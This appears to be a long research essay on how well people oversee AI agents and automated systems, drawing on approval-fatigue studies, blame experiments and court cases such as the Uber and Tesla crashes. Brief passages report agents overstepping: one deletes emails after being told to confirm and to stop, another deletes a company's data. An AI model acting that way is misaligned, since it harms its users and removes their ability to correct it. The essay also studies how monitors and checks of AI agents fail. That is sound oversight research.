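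Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Refusals fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the main explanation, because about five in six testers did not refuse the command even early in a session. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was promoting an automated alternative to human approval. The testers might also have been more careful on their own projects.

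People did better in an experiment with 113 participants from outside the software industry. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had them supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions, compared with 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test. The difference is probably due largely to the tasks. Yan's participants read plain descriptions of a few actions, many of them unwanted, while Anthropic's testers had to spot one bad command among many ordinary ones. Some of Yan's participants may also have approved the lounge pass because they wanted it.

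More time and skill seem to help people catch an agent's mistakes. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic checks. Participants had been warned that the checks covered only basic functions. They found and fixed 28 of the 71 faults (39 per cent). Beginners resolved 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with agents made no difference. Tasks took 10.8 minutes on average when people resolved the fault and 5.8 when they did not, although some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

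The people who missed a fault usually did not realize it. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. An overseer this confident will not ask for help, and may later struggle to explain the approval once they see it was wrong.

A clearer display does not necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues redesigned the record of a web-browsing agent's work to list the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were right. They found errors faster with the new design, but their overall accuracy rose only from 73 to 77 per cent. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7, compared with 3.6 under the old design. The sample is tiny, but a column of green ticks could plausibly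 reassure people more than it informs them, as it did the clerk.

If reviewers miss this much, a rule that requires human review may do harm by making a system look safer than it is. Ben Green argues this about government in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people are unable to provide the oversight the policies call for. The policies then legitimise flawed algorithms, because a government can point to the official who has the final say and face less scrutiny of the algorithm itself. Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works.

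His argument carries over to companies fairly well. The clerk's click lets the firm tell its clients that a person approves every payment, which is true but uninformative. Human review still has value. A reviewer who blocks 60 per cent of unwanted actions prevents a lot of trouble, as long as nobody has dropped other safeguards on the assumption that the reviewer will block them all.

### Supervising without reading everything

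The best reply is that a supervisor should not have to read everything if the firm has set limits and approval points in advance, as Singapore's framework advises. Developers seem to want this. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would make them give agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers were that agents should be bounded, observable or reversible.

For the payment agent, the firm could allow transfers only to suppliers already on file and cap what the agent can spend in a day. It could delay transfers for a few hours so that someone can cancel them. Most usefully, it could hold any payment to a changed account until the clerk has rung the supplier. If four of the three hundred payments involve new details (again an invented figure), the clerk has 20 minutes of calls to make instead of 25 hours. The clerk could then do the job, so it would be fairer to blame the clerk if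 the calls weren't made.

Software has to enforce such limits from outside the agent. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting emails from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A sandbox, an environment that the agent cannot act outside, gives much firmer protection and does not depend on anyone reading prompts. However, someone has to configure it for each new capability, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Making an agent's actions reversible also takes preparation, such as keeping backups where the agent cannot reach them. This precaution matters in cases like that of PocketOS, a software company whose data an agent deleted.

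Rules also work only if someone is willing to make them firm. Yan asked one group of participants to set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. The "never" rules blocked every unwanted action they covered. But people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions they were asked about. Overall, the group blocked only about 40 per cent of unwanted actions, less than the group who were asked to approve each action from the start. An employer may find it easier than an individual to commit to "never", particularly if it has thought about the risks before the agent asks.

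Automated checks can take over much of the routine approval. In Anthropic's experiment, its classifier, which judges each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Testers caught only 6 that it had let through, so also requiring a person to approve every action would have raised the total blocked only to 943, or 89.6 per cent. Testers might add more if the classifier sent them only the doubtful cases, but the experiment did not test that. Anthropic has made the automated check the default for most Claude Code users, but still advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is reasonable if the reviewer has only a few such changes to consider and knows the system well.

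Dissanayake and colleagues' results support selective alerts. Their participants readily identified faults when a check visibly failed, but this seems to have raised their general alertness only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 hidden faults in tasks straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (from six people) when a task without faults came in between. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a firm that tests its overseers with planted errors can respond to a missed one with a break, a change of task or retraining. They acknowledge that such testing is workplace surveillance and that an employer could reuse the results in performance reviews.

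These measures suit tasks in which software can recognise a harmful action before it happens, or someone can undo it afterwards. These include much of what companies ask agents to do, such as editing a copy of a program, drafting emails for a person to send, booking travel within a budget and paying known suppliers. The overseer can reasonably check only the exceptions and a sample of the rest. But the clerk usually cannot introduce the limits, because the designer has to offer them and the firm has to switch them on.

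Limits help much less when an agent has permission for every step but gets the substance wrong. No spending cap would have caught the fruit-fly shortcut. If an agent includes a confidential figure in an authorised email, nobody can undo it. The recruitment agent is even harder to supervise, because each rejection may look defensible on its own, and unfairness to people with career breaks may show only across hundreds of candidates. The HR officer could read every application without rushing and still miss it, unless someone also compares results across groups.

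## Whom do people blame when a supervised machine fails?

When a human and a machine both make a mistake, people in most experiments blame the human more. But in the one nationally representative sample, the difference was under three points on a 100-point scale. When asked who is liable for the damage, people tend to rate the manufacturer or the hospital as more liable than the human. The experiments better support a narrower version of Elish's claim, that adding a human, or just a control that a human could have used, takes some of the blame off the company.

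Unlike the headlines and accident reports Elish used, experiments let researchers change one detail of a story and see whether participants assign blame differently. But the participants judge invented accidents and have nothing at stake. The experiments also concern cars, hospitals, bank loans and drones, so applying their results to the finance clerk takes some guesswork.

### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

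Awad et al. (2020) asked people in the United States to judge fatal crashes of cars with two drivers. The main driver steers, and the standby driver watches and should step in if the main driver makes an error. Each can be a human or a machine. The clerk's role is most like that of the human in a Tesla on Autopilot, who watches while the machine steers.

In the most relevant scenario, the main driver stays on course towards a pedestrian and the standby driver fails to swerve, so both make a mistake. Participants rated the human, and either the car or the company that designed it, on a 100-point scale of blame. Some studies also included a 100-point scale for how much each had caused the death. The last column shows how many more points the human received than the machine.

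| Study | Participants | What they read | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Crashes of cars with two drivers | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | The same, with separate groups judging one-driver cars | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Crashes where the drivers could hit one pedestrian or five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Realistic newspaper articles about a crash | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000, nationally representative | Realistic newspaper articles about a crash | 2.6 |

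Participants blamed the human more every time, but only slightly more in the representative sample. In that study, the regression estimates for all drivers, human and machine, were between 66 and 70. The two newspaper studies used nearly the same materials, so the gap probably fell from 10.7 points to 2.6 because the participants were different.

Awad and Levine argue that juries would tend to absolve manufacturers after crashes like these, and that safety standards may therefore need to come from federal law instead of lawsuits. A gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence for that. The second study provides stronger evidence, since the machine averaged 75.6 points when it drove alone and 59.5 when a human was on standby. This result is close to Elish's picture of a human who protects the technology. Some of the difference may be ordinary sharing of blame, since there is no human driver to share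 it when the machine drives alone. The representative study did not include a car without a human driver, so it could not test whether the wider public would also blame a machine less when a human is on standby.

Having the last chance to act made little difference to a driver's rating. When both drivers erred, the standby driver's rating ranged from 6.8 points below the main driver's to 1.7 above it, depending on the study. Participants cared much more about whether a driver had made a mistake. In another scenario, the main driver was on a safe course and the standby driver swerved into the pedestrian. In the first study, the driver who had erred scored about 64 points more than the one who had not, and whether that driver was human or machine made no reliable difference.

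The clerk's case is a double mistake, because the agent accepted the forged details and the clerk approved them. If the agent had sent the money after the clerk refused, people would presumably have blamed the agent or its designer.

Awad and Levine also point to press coverage of the first fatal Autopilot crash, in 2016. A rumour spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but investigators later found no evidence for it. This fits Elish's view of early press coverage, although a single crash is only anecdotal evidence.

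### A manual mode that nobody has time to use

Elish's idea also depends on the human having limited control. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing this by varying whether the human could in theory have taken over.

In one experiment described in *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024), 136 Norwegians read a story set in 2035 about the owner of a self-driving car that is safer than human drivers. The car swerves into traffic and badly injures two people. Half the participants learned that the car could only drive itself, and the other half that it had a manual mode which the owner had chosen not to use. On seven-point scales, they rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, how angry they felt, and how liable the owner and the manufacturer were.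 Participants condemned the owner more when the car had a manual mode.

Arnestad and colleagues found the same with a surgical robot that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI system that missed a cancer on an X-ray, and a stock-picking program that put all of a widow's money into a company that went bankrupt hours later. They report that people assign the human more responsibility even when the human lacks the time or ability to take control.

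A further experiment with 454 Americans looked at why people blame the human. When a manual mode existed, participants were more likely to see the human as a cause of the accident and to imagine that the human could have prevented it. Participants still blamed the human when they learned that the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a person.

It is hard to see why owners should deserve more blame because their car has a manual mode. They did choose to let the car drive, but that was the sensible choice if it drives better than people do.

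This is a problem for laws such as Article 14 of the AI Act. An overseer needs the powers to override and stop a system, but if the agent finishes before anyone could use them, they may mainly make the overseer look more at fault. People may also want such controls without designers and deployers pushing them. In another of the experiments, most of 97 Americans wanted a manual mode in their own car even though it made the car 10 per cent more expensive and worse at driving.

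### Loan decisions shared with an AI

The studies closest to office work are four experiments, with 1,801 participants in total, in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026). In each, a bank employee assesses loan applications with a teammate, and the team makes a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story doesn't indicate which of the two was at fault. Its versions differ only in whether the teammate is a person or an AI.

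Participants rated the employee's responsibility between 7 and 14 points higher, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI rather than a person. In the experiment with the largest difference, they rated it 65.6 with an AI teammate and 51.4 with a human one. The researchers did not publicly commit to an analysis before collecting the data, but the effect appeared in all four studies.

It also appeared when participants imagined being the employee. In the last experiment, they gave themselves 55.6 points with an AI teammate and 45.3 with a human one, though they had no reason to think the mistake was theirs. This gives some support to Elish's suggestion that self-blame keeps people from using their legal rights, although the experiments did not test whether anyone would give up a claim.

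Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as less free to choose than a person, which helped explain why they held the employee more responsible. If that is right, the effect could weaken as AI agents take on longer tasks and people come to see them as making their own decisions. The employee in the story was a teammate, not an overseer, and people might expect more of someone whose job was to catch mistakes.

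### When the radiologist disagrees with the AI

Mock-jury studies come closer to measuring legal liability than rating scales do, because jurors have to reach a verdict. Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain, and in the other a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had spotted the problem, and whether jurors learned how often the AI makes mistakes.

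Just over 56 per cent of participants sided with the patient when the story of the brain bleed involved no AI. The share was 50 per cent when the AI also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI found it but the radiologist did not.

The version in which both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleed tests Elish's idea, because the machine failed and the human failed to correct it. The radiologist did slightly better there than with no AI, so these jurors did not make the radiologist take the blame for the machine's failure. They heavily penalized radiologists who had contradicted an AI that turned out to be right. The clerk would be in that position if the agent had marked the new bank details as suspicious and the clerk had approved the payment anyway.

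An overseer who knows about this penalty has a selfish reason to go along with the machine when unsure. If both are wrong, the overseer can partly defend themselves by pointing to the machine's agreement, but if only the overseer is wrong, the machine's output becomes evidence against them. Automation bias could then be partly self-protection, and training overseers about the bias would not remove that motive.

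Information about the AI's errors helped the radiologist's defense. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleed, the share of jurors siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they also learned how often the AI's negative results are wrong. Bernstein thinks many people assume that AI gets everything right. An accused overseer would therefore want these error rates in evidence, but the designer or the deployer is more likely to have them.

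Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a follow-up by several of the same researchers, in which nearly 300 mock jurors considered another missed brain bleed. Some heard about a radiologist who reviewed the scan once, after the AI had flagged it as abnormal, and others about a radiologist who interpreted it twice. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a health-care journal, Bernstein called this a trade-off, since a second reading takes time but seems to reduce liability. The radiologist missed the bleed in both versions, so the jurors gave credit for care that had not helped the patient. An overseer with three hundred payments to check can't easily review each one twice to get the same credit.

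Mock verdicts still differ considerably from real ones. Participants in the 2025 study decided whether the radiologist was liable, but weren't asked to divide the fault with a hospital or a software company. Real jurors may have to do so. In 2025 a Florida jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault for a fatal Autopilot crash to the driver and 33 per cent to Tesla. Real jurors also deliberate together and hear both sides' experts. Many disputes never reach a jury, because the parties settle or the employer deals with the matter internally.

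### How responsible overseers feel

In most of these studies, outsiders judge someone else. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), the 274 participants acted as the overseer themselves while watching ten short videos of an autonomous delivery drone. Each time the drone got into trouble, six possible actions appeared on the screen, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI system greyed out actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

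Afterwards, participants rated their own moral responsibility on a seven-point scale. Those with only one available action felt significantly less responsible than those with two, four or six, whose ratings did not differ significantly from one another.

The design may exaggerate this a little. Everyone experienced at least one crash, because every action on the last flight led to one. But the AI system never removed the correct action, so people with only one action available made better decisions than the rest and caused fewer crashes through their own mistakes. That alone could have made them feel less responsible.

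Faas and colleagues found that ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change between conditions, even though overseers felt less responsible in some of them. Ratings of the AI differed significantly between the groups with one option and six, although the researchers' summary of the results reports no change for the AI either.

People rarely rejected every action (fewer than 2 per cent of decisions), even when only one was left, probably because refusing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call the option of a refusal like that a pseudo-choice and warn that designers may be tempted to offer such options to make overseers appear in control. They argue that such oversight should not satisfy the AI Act.

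The clerk's power to reject a payment may have been a pseudo-choice too. An outsider would see two buttons and might conclude that the clerk had a real choice. If the clerk saw approving as the only realistic option, they may have felt little responsibility until someone held them to account. The two could disagree in good faith because only the outsider would count rejection as an option.

### When people blame the company or the machine

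Participants in Arnestad and colleagues' study considered the manufacturer or the hospital more liable than the human in every field. A manual mode narrowed the gap but did not close it. The study's evidence that people blame humans for AI mistakes therefore needs the caveat that most of the liability still went to an organisation.

The wording of the question may help explain why Awad and Levine got a different ranking. People might take "liable" to mean who should pay, which a manufacturer can do, and "blameworthy" to mean who behaved badly. The manufacturer's car in the 2035 story also did all the driving, while the human in the two-driver car had a duty to watch the road and failed. Leaving out the company probably isn't the reason, since some of their participants rated the company and others rated the car, with similar scores.

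The human's disadvantage seems to disappear when neither the human nor the machine supervises the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies with 628 participants about humans and machines that act independently in driving, medicine and the military. In the first two studies, participants blamed those who broke a norm more than those who followed one, and the difference was no larger for humans than for machines. Supervision may make the human easier to blame, because a supervisor is answerable for the machine's mistakes as well as their own.

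Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2024), in *Moral reasoning in a digital age*, offer an explanation that fits many of these results. In their follow-up study on wrong AI classifications, how much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had an obligation to prevent the harm and the capacity to do so. An employer creates the obligation by appointing an overseer, and a manual mode or an "approve" button makes the overseer appear to have the capacity. An outsider would not know that three hundred payments had taken away most of the clerk's capacity unless someone pointed it out.

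Knowledge also affects capacity. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick studied vehicles and soldiers in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*. They found that blame shifted from the human to others when the human was less involved or did not know about the programming behind the harm. A clerk who did not know that the agent accepted bank details from emails would probably be blamed less, provided that people believed the clerk.

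People also differ in how readily they blame the machine itself. Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* found that people who see a human-like mind in an AI blame it more. Nyilasy and colleagues found that perceived autonomy, but not perceived mind, explained their effect. A company that gives its agent a name and a job title might therefore direct some blame towards software that can't pay damages or be dismissed. Presenting the agent as an employee might also weaken supervision, since managers in an experiment described in SUCCESS's *Why Treating AI Like an Employee Backfires at Work* (2026) scrutinised AI "employees" less closely than AI tools.

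Many of these experiments did not ask participants about the deployer. Awad and Levine asked only about a driver and a car or its maker, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the overseer's organisation. Participants who could not blame the deployer for the clerk's workload might blame the clerk instead, and nobody could tell from the results.

### What managers and workers say

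Workplace surveys include the organisation among those who might be blamed, but they cover AI failures in general. The Wharton School and the research firm GBK Collective surveyed 1,416 leaders and employees at large US companies for Knowledge at Wharton's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026). According to Bramwell's summary in *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (2026), opinion is split, and managers say it is unclear who should be held responsible when an AI system goes wrong.

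In the same survey, 67 per cent of companies said they use agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17 per cent let agents act autonomously (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). Many of the rest presumably rely on people to approve or check what the agents do, so the question of blame is a practical one for them.

The survey also found that 78 per cent of leaders believe employees receive adequate AI training, compared with 56 per cent of entry- and mid-level employees. This gap may predict future blame better than answers to a direct question would. A manager who thinks the clerk was well trained will probably judge the missed forgery more harshly than the clerk's colleagues do, and the manager decides on discipline.

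Other surveys also find confusion. The Conference Board, a business research group, surveyed 775 leaders in several countries, and 37 per cent said that ownership of AI-related leadership decisions was inconsistent or unclear (Sugue, 2026, *AI adoption outpaces leadership change, report says*). *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), a round-up of surveys, lists answers ranging from the chief technology officer to the vendor and the board.

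Asana, which sells work-management software, asked workers who is accountable when an AI agent fails. According to Startups Magazine, 20 per cent chose the end user, 18 per cent the IT team and 9 per cent the agent's creator, while 39 per cent said nobody was responsible or that they did not know. Asana has a commercial interest in portraying accountability as a problem to solve, but the figures do not suggest that workers automatically blame the person using the agent.

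These survey answers may not reliably predict what a firm does after a loss. A manager who answers that responsibility is unclear can still discipline the clerk later, when the log shows who clicked "approve".

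## How have courts treated people supervising automated cars and aircraft?

American criminal courts have convicted drivers who should have been supervising an automated car, but gave them probation instead of prison. The companies behind the machines have mostly faced civil cases. But a French appeal court convicted an airline and an aircraft maker of manslaughter and assigned no responsibility to the pilots.

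Unlike the experiments, these court cases involve real penalties, but only a few exist. Four of them show most of what courts have done so far.

| Case | Person supervising | Outcome for that person | Outcome for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Arizona, 2018 | Rafaela Vasquez, safety driver | Guilty plea to endangerment, three years' probation | No prosecution; settlement with the victim's family |
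| Tesla on Autopilot, California, 2019 | Kevin Aziz Riad, driver | No-contest plea to vehicular manslaughter, two years' probation | No criminal charge |
| Tesla on Autopilot, Florida, 2019 | George McGee, driver | Settled before the trial; the jury gave him 67 per cent of the fault | 33 per cent of the fault, $243 million in damages; appeal pending |
| Air France Flight 447, 2009 | Three pilots | Died in the crash | Manslaughter convictions for Airbus and Air France; both companies appealing |

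### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel of a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental self-driving system. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the system made a mistake. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when Elaine Herzberg began pushing a bicycle across the road where there was no crossing. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her.

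The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It tracked her until the crash but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The system kept reclassifying her, and *Blind Spot* explains that each change reset the tracking, so the system did not register that she was moving into the car's path. With 1.5 seconds left, it planned to steer around what it treated as a stationary object. It then identified a moving bicycle on a collision course and abandoned the plan. It did not recognise an emergency until 1.2 seconds before the impact, Smart Cities Dive reports.

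Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The company said that Volvo had designed the car for a human driver and that the two systems were not compatible at the time, according to Streetsblog USA. Uber had also designed its system not to brake hard if that would only make a crash less severe, and relied on the human to brake in those cases. The car therefore slowed gently. It alerted Vasquez about a fifth of a second before the impact, too late for anyone to respond.

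Vasquez had to spot Herzberg herself, but video from inside the car shows her looking for an extended period towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system as the probable cause.

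The NTSB also listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against automation complacency, the loss of attention that tends to set in when someone watches a machine that usually works. It called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut the safety drivers in each test car from two to one, as Fortune (2019) reported, while General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, used two. The Uber unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

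The NTSB does not assign fault, although the term "probable cause" makes its finding against Vasquez sound like a verdict. Federal law also bars anyone from using the agency's accident reports as evidence in a suit for damages. Tempe's police chief, by contrast, told a reporter within days of the crash that Uber would probably not be at fault and that the driver could face charges, as Elish recounts. The NTSB published its preliminary report, which described the disabled braking, two months later.

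In March 2019 a prosecutor from Yavapai County, who had taken over the case because the local office had a potential conflict of interest, found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Her published letter did not explain how she reached that conclusion. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so the plea did not require her to admit causing the death. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article, explains that her conviction is an "undesignated" felony, which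 a court can reduce to a misdemeanour if she completes her probation.

The article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. According to the NTSB's findings, an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg early enough not to need an instant response. It is harder to say how long Uber could reasonably expect one person to stay attentive, given what vigilance research had shown decades before. Vasquez had a working brake pedal and a view of the road, so she had more control than Elish's definition of a moral crumple zone suggests. But Uber had removed both the second person and the backup brakes, and a criminal court punished only Vasquez. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury compared her conduct with the company's.

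### The prosecution of Kevin Aziz Riad

Unlike Vasquez, an employee testing a prototype, Kevin Aziz Riad was driving a Tesla sold to the public. Its Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver must watch the road and remains responsible for stopping.

On 29 December 2019, Aziz Riad's Model S left a freeway near Los Angeles with Autopilot on. It ran a red light at 74 mph and hit a Honda Civic, killing the two people inside. He could have braked, but a Tesla engineer testified that nobody did, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*.

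Prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported for the Associated Press that he appeared to be the first person in the United States to face a felony charge over a fatal crash in a partially automated car. He pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to no contest, which means accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He had faced more than seven years in prison, but in June 2023 a judge gave him two years' probation, 90 days of house arrest, 100 hours of community service and a programme at a hospital and morgue. That December, the court ordered him to pay $23,000 in restitution.

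In the same month, after a two-year federal investigation, Tesla recalled more than two million vehicles to fix what Fortune (2023) called a defective system for making sure that drivers pay attention while using Autopilot. The judge had sentenced Aziz Riad six months before the recall, and his plea meant that no trial examined what Tesla's design had contributed. The recall does not prove that a better system would have made Riad brake, and a defect in the car would not necessarily excuse gross negligence by its driver.

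Experts saw the charges against a Tesla driver as a warning that drivers could not rely on systems like Autopilot and might be prosecuted after a fatal crash, according to The Star's *As a criminal case against a Tesla driver wraps up* (2023). By then, US regulators were investigating Tesla's driver-assistance systems in at least 35 crashes that had killed 17 people. Prosecuting a driver may make some others more careful, but it gives the designer little reason to change the system.

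### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury did compare the fault of the driver and the designer after George McGee's crash. On 25 April 2019, McGee was using Autopilot on a two-lane country road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the system continued to steer. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries.

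McGee's own statements were damaging. He told the emergency operator that he had dropped his phone and had not been looking. He later accepted that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, or about 11 seconds at 62 mph. These admissions appear in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pretrial ruling. McGee also said he had known that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's, but he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

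The same ruling describes Tesla's decisions. Its manual said drivers should use Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, only on highways and limited-access roads, but the company let them switch it on elsewhere. An NTSB report on an earlier fatal crash had recommended that carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for and monitor drivers' attention more effectively, but Tesla did not respond to the report.

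Tesla also had a record of McGee's misuse of Autopilot but had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his access to it. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. After a strikeout, he would often pull over, shift into Park and back into Drive, and carry on using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

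In the final moments, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It did not warn McGee about any of them or apply its emergency brakes. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled the automatic braking.

Tesla argued that McGee was the only cause of the crash. Judge Beth Bloom left that question to a jury. Under Florida law an injury can have several legal causes, and a driver who admits responsibility is not necessarily the only one responsible. The plaintiffs had evidence that Autopilot's design made drivers complacent and that Tesla allowed untrained customers to use it on roads where it was likely to fail.

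That evidence had weaknesses. The victims' own experts conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and drivers not using Autopilot have run the same stop sign. But the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, had concluded that Autopilot's controls did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and that its name could lead people to overestimate its abilities.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. Tesla's share of the compensation came to $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. (Some reports gave a total of $329 million, because they counted the full compensation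 of $129 million and not only Tesla's third.)

*Tesla Argues It Deserves a New Florida Trial* reports that McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled a lawsuit over Benavides Leon's death. The jury's decision to assign him 67 per cent of the blame therefore cost him nothing more, but each percentage point reduced Tesla's share of the compensation by about $1.3 million.

Judge Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court for Florida, Alabama and Georgia. The appeal was still pending on 9 July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) last updated its page on the case.

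Several business groups support Tesla. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), they describe McGee as a reckless driver who misused a reasonably safe car. They say the victims identified no car on sale in 2019 that would have prevented the crash. The victims had argued that Tesla should have restricted where Autopilot worked, watched drivers with a camera and made the car brake for hazards outside its lane. The groups reply that none of this was standard at the time, and that the extra braking could have made cars stop for hazards that weren't there. They also warn that the verdict would discourage companies from introducing new safety features.

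The argument about braking is fairly strong, because a car that brakes for no reason can cause a crash. The argument about where Autopilot could be used is weaker. Tesla's manual told customers not to use Autosteer on roads like this one, and since 2017 General Motors had been selling a system that worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to check the driver's attention. A court could still find that the law did not require Tesla to match that system.

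The punitive damages may be easier to attack. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla, argues that Florida law rules them out because Tesla followed industry standards. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million but leave the jury's division of fault intact.

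Tesla has successfully blamed the driver before. In the first trial over a fatal crash linked to Autopilot, the driver had been drinking and the jury found that Tesla was not to blame, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*. Benavides Leon and Angulo, however, were bystanders who had not chosen to use Autopilot. Jurors may be more willing to find against a designer when the person seeking damages did nothing wrong, even if they think the driver was also at fault.

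### Air France Flight 447

The pilots of Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, were paying attention and trying to save the aircraft, but they misunderstood what it was doing.

Ice blocked the pitot tubes, the sensors that measure airspeed. Without a reliable airspeed reading, the autopilot switched off and the flight controls changed from "normal law" to "alternate law". In normal law, the computers override any pilot command that would make the aircraft stall (lose lift because the wings meet the air at too steep an angle). Alternate law lacks that protection. The pilots had to fly by hand in a storm, and they then made a mistake that normal law would have corrected.

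One of the two junior pilots at the controls pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. Pilots recover from a stall by pushing the nose down. At one point, one pilot pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither knew what the other was doing because the Airbus's control sticks do not transmit one pilot's movements to the other. The stall warning made things worse. It stopped when the angle became extreme, because the computer treated the reading as invalid, and it came back each time a pilot lowered the nose and the reading became valid again. The aircraft hit the Atlantic four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

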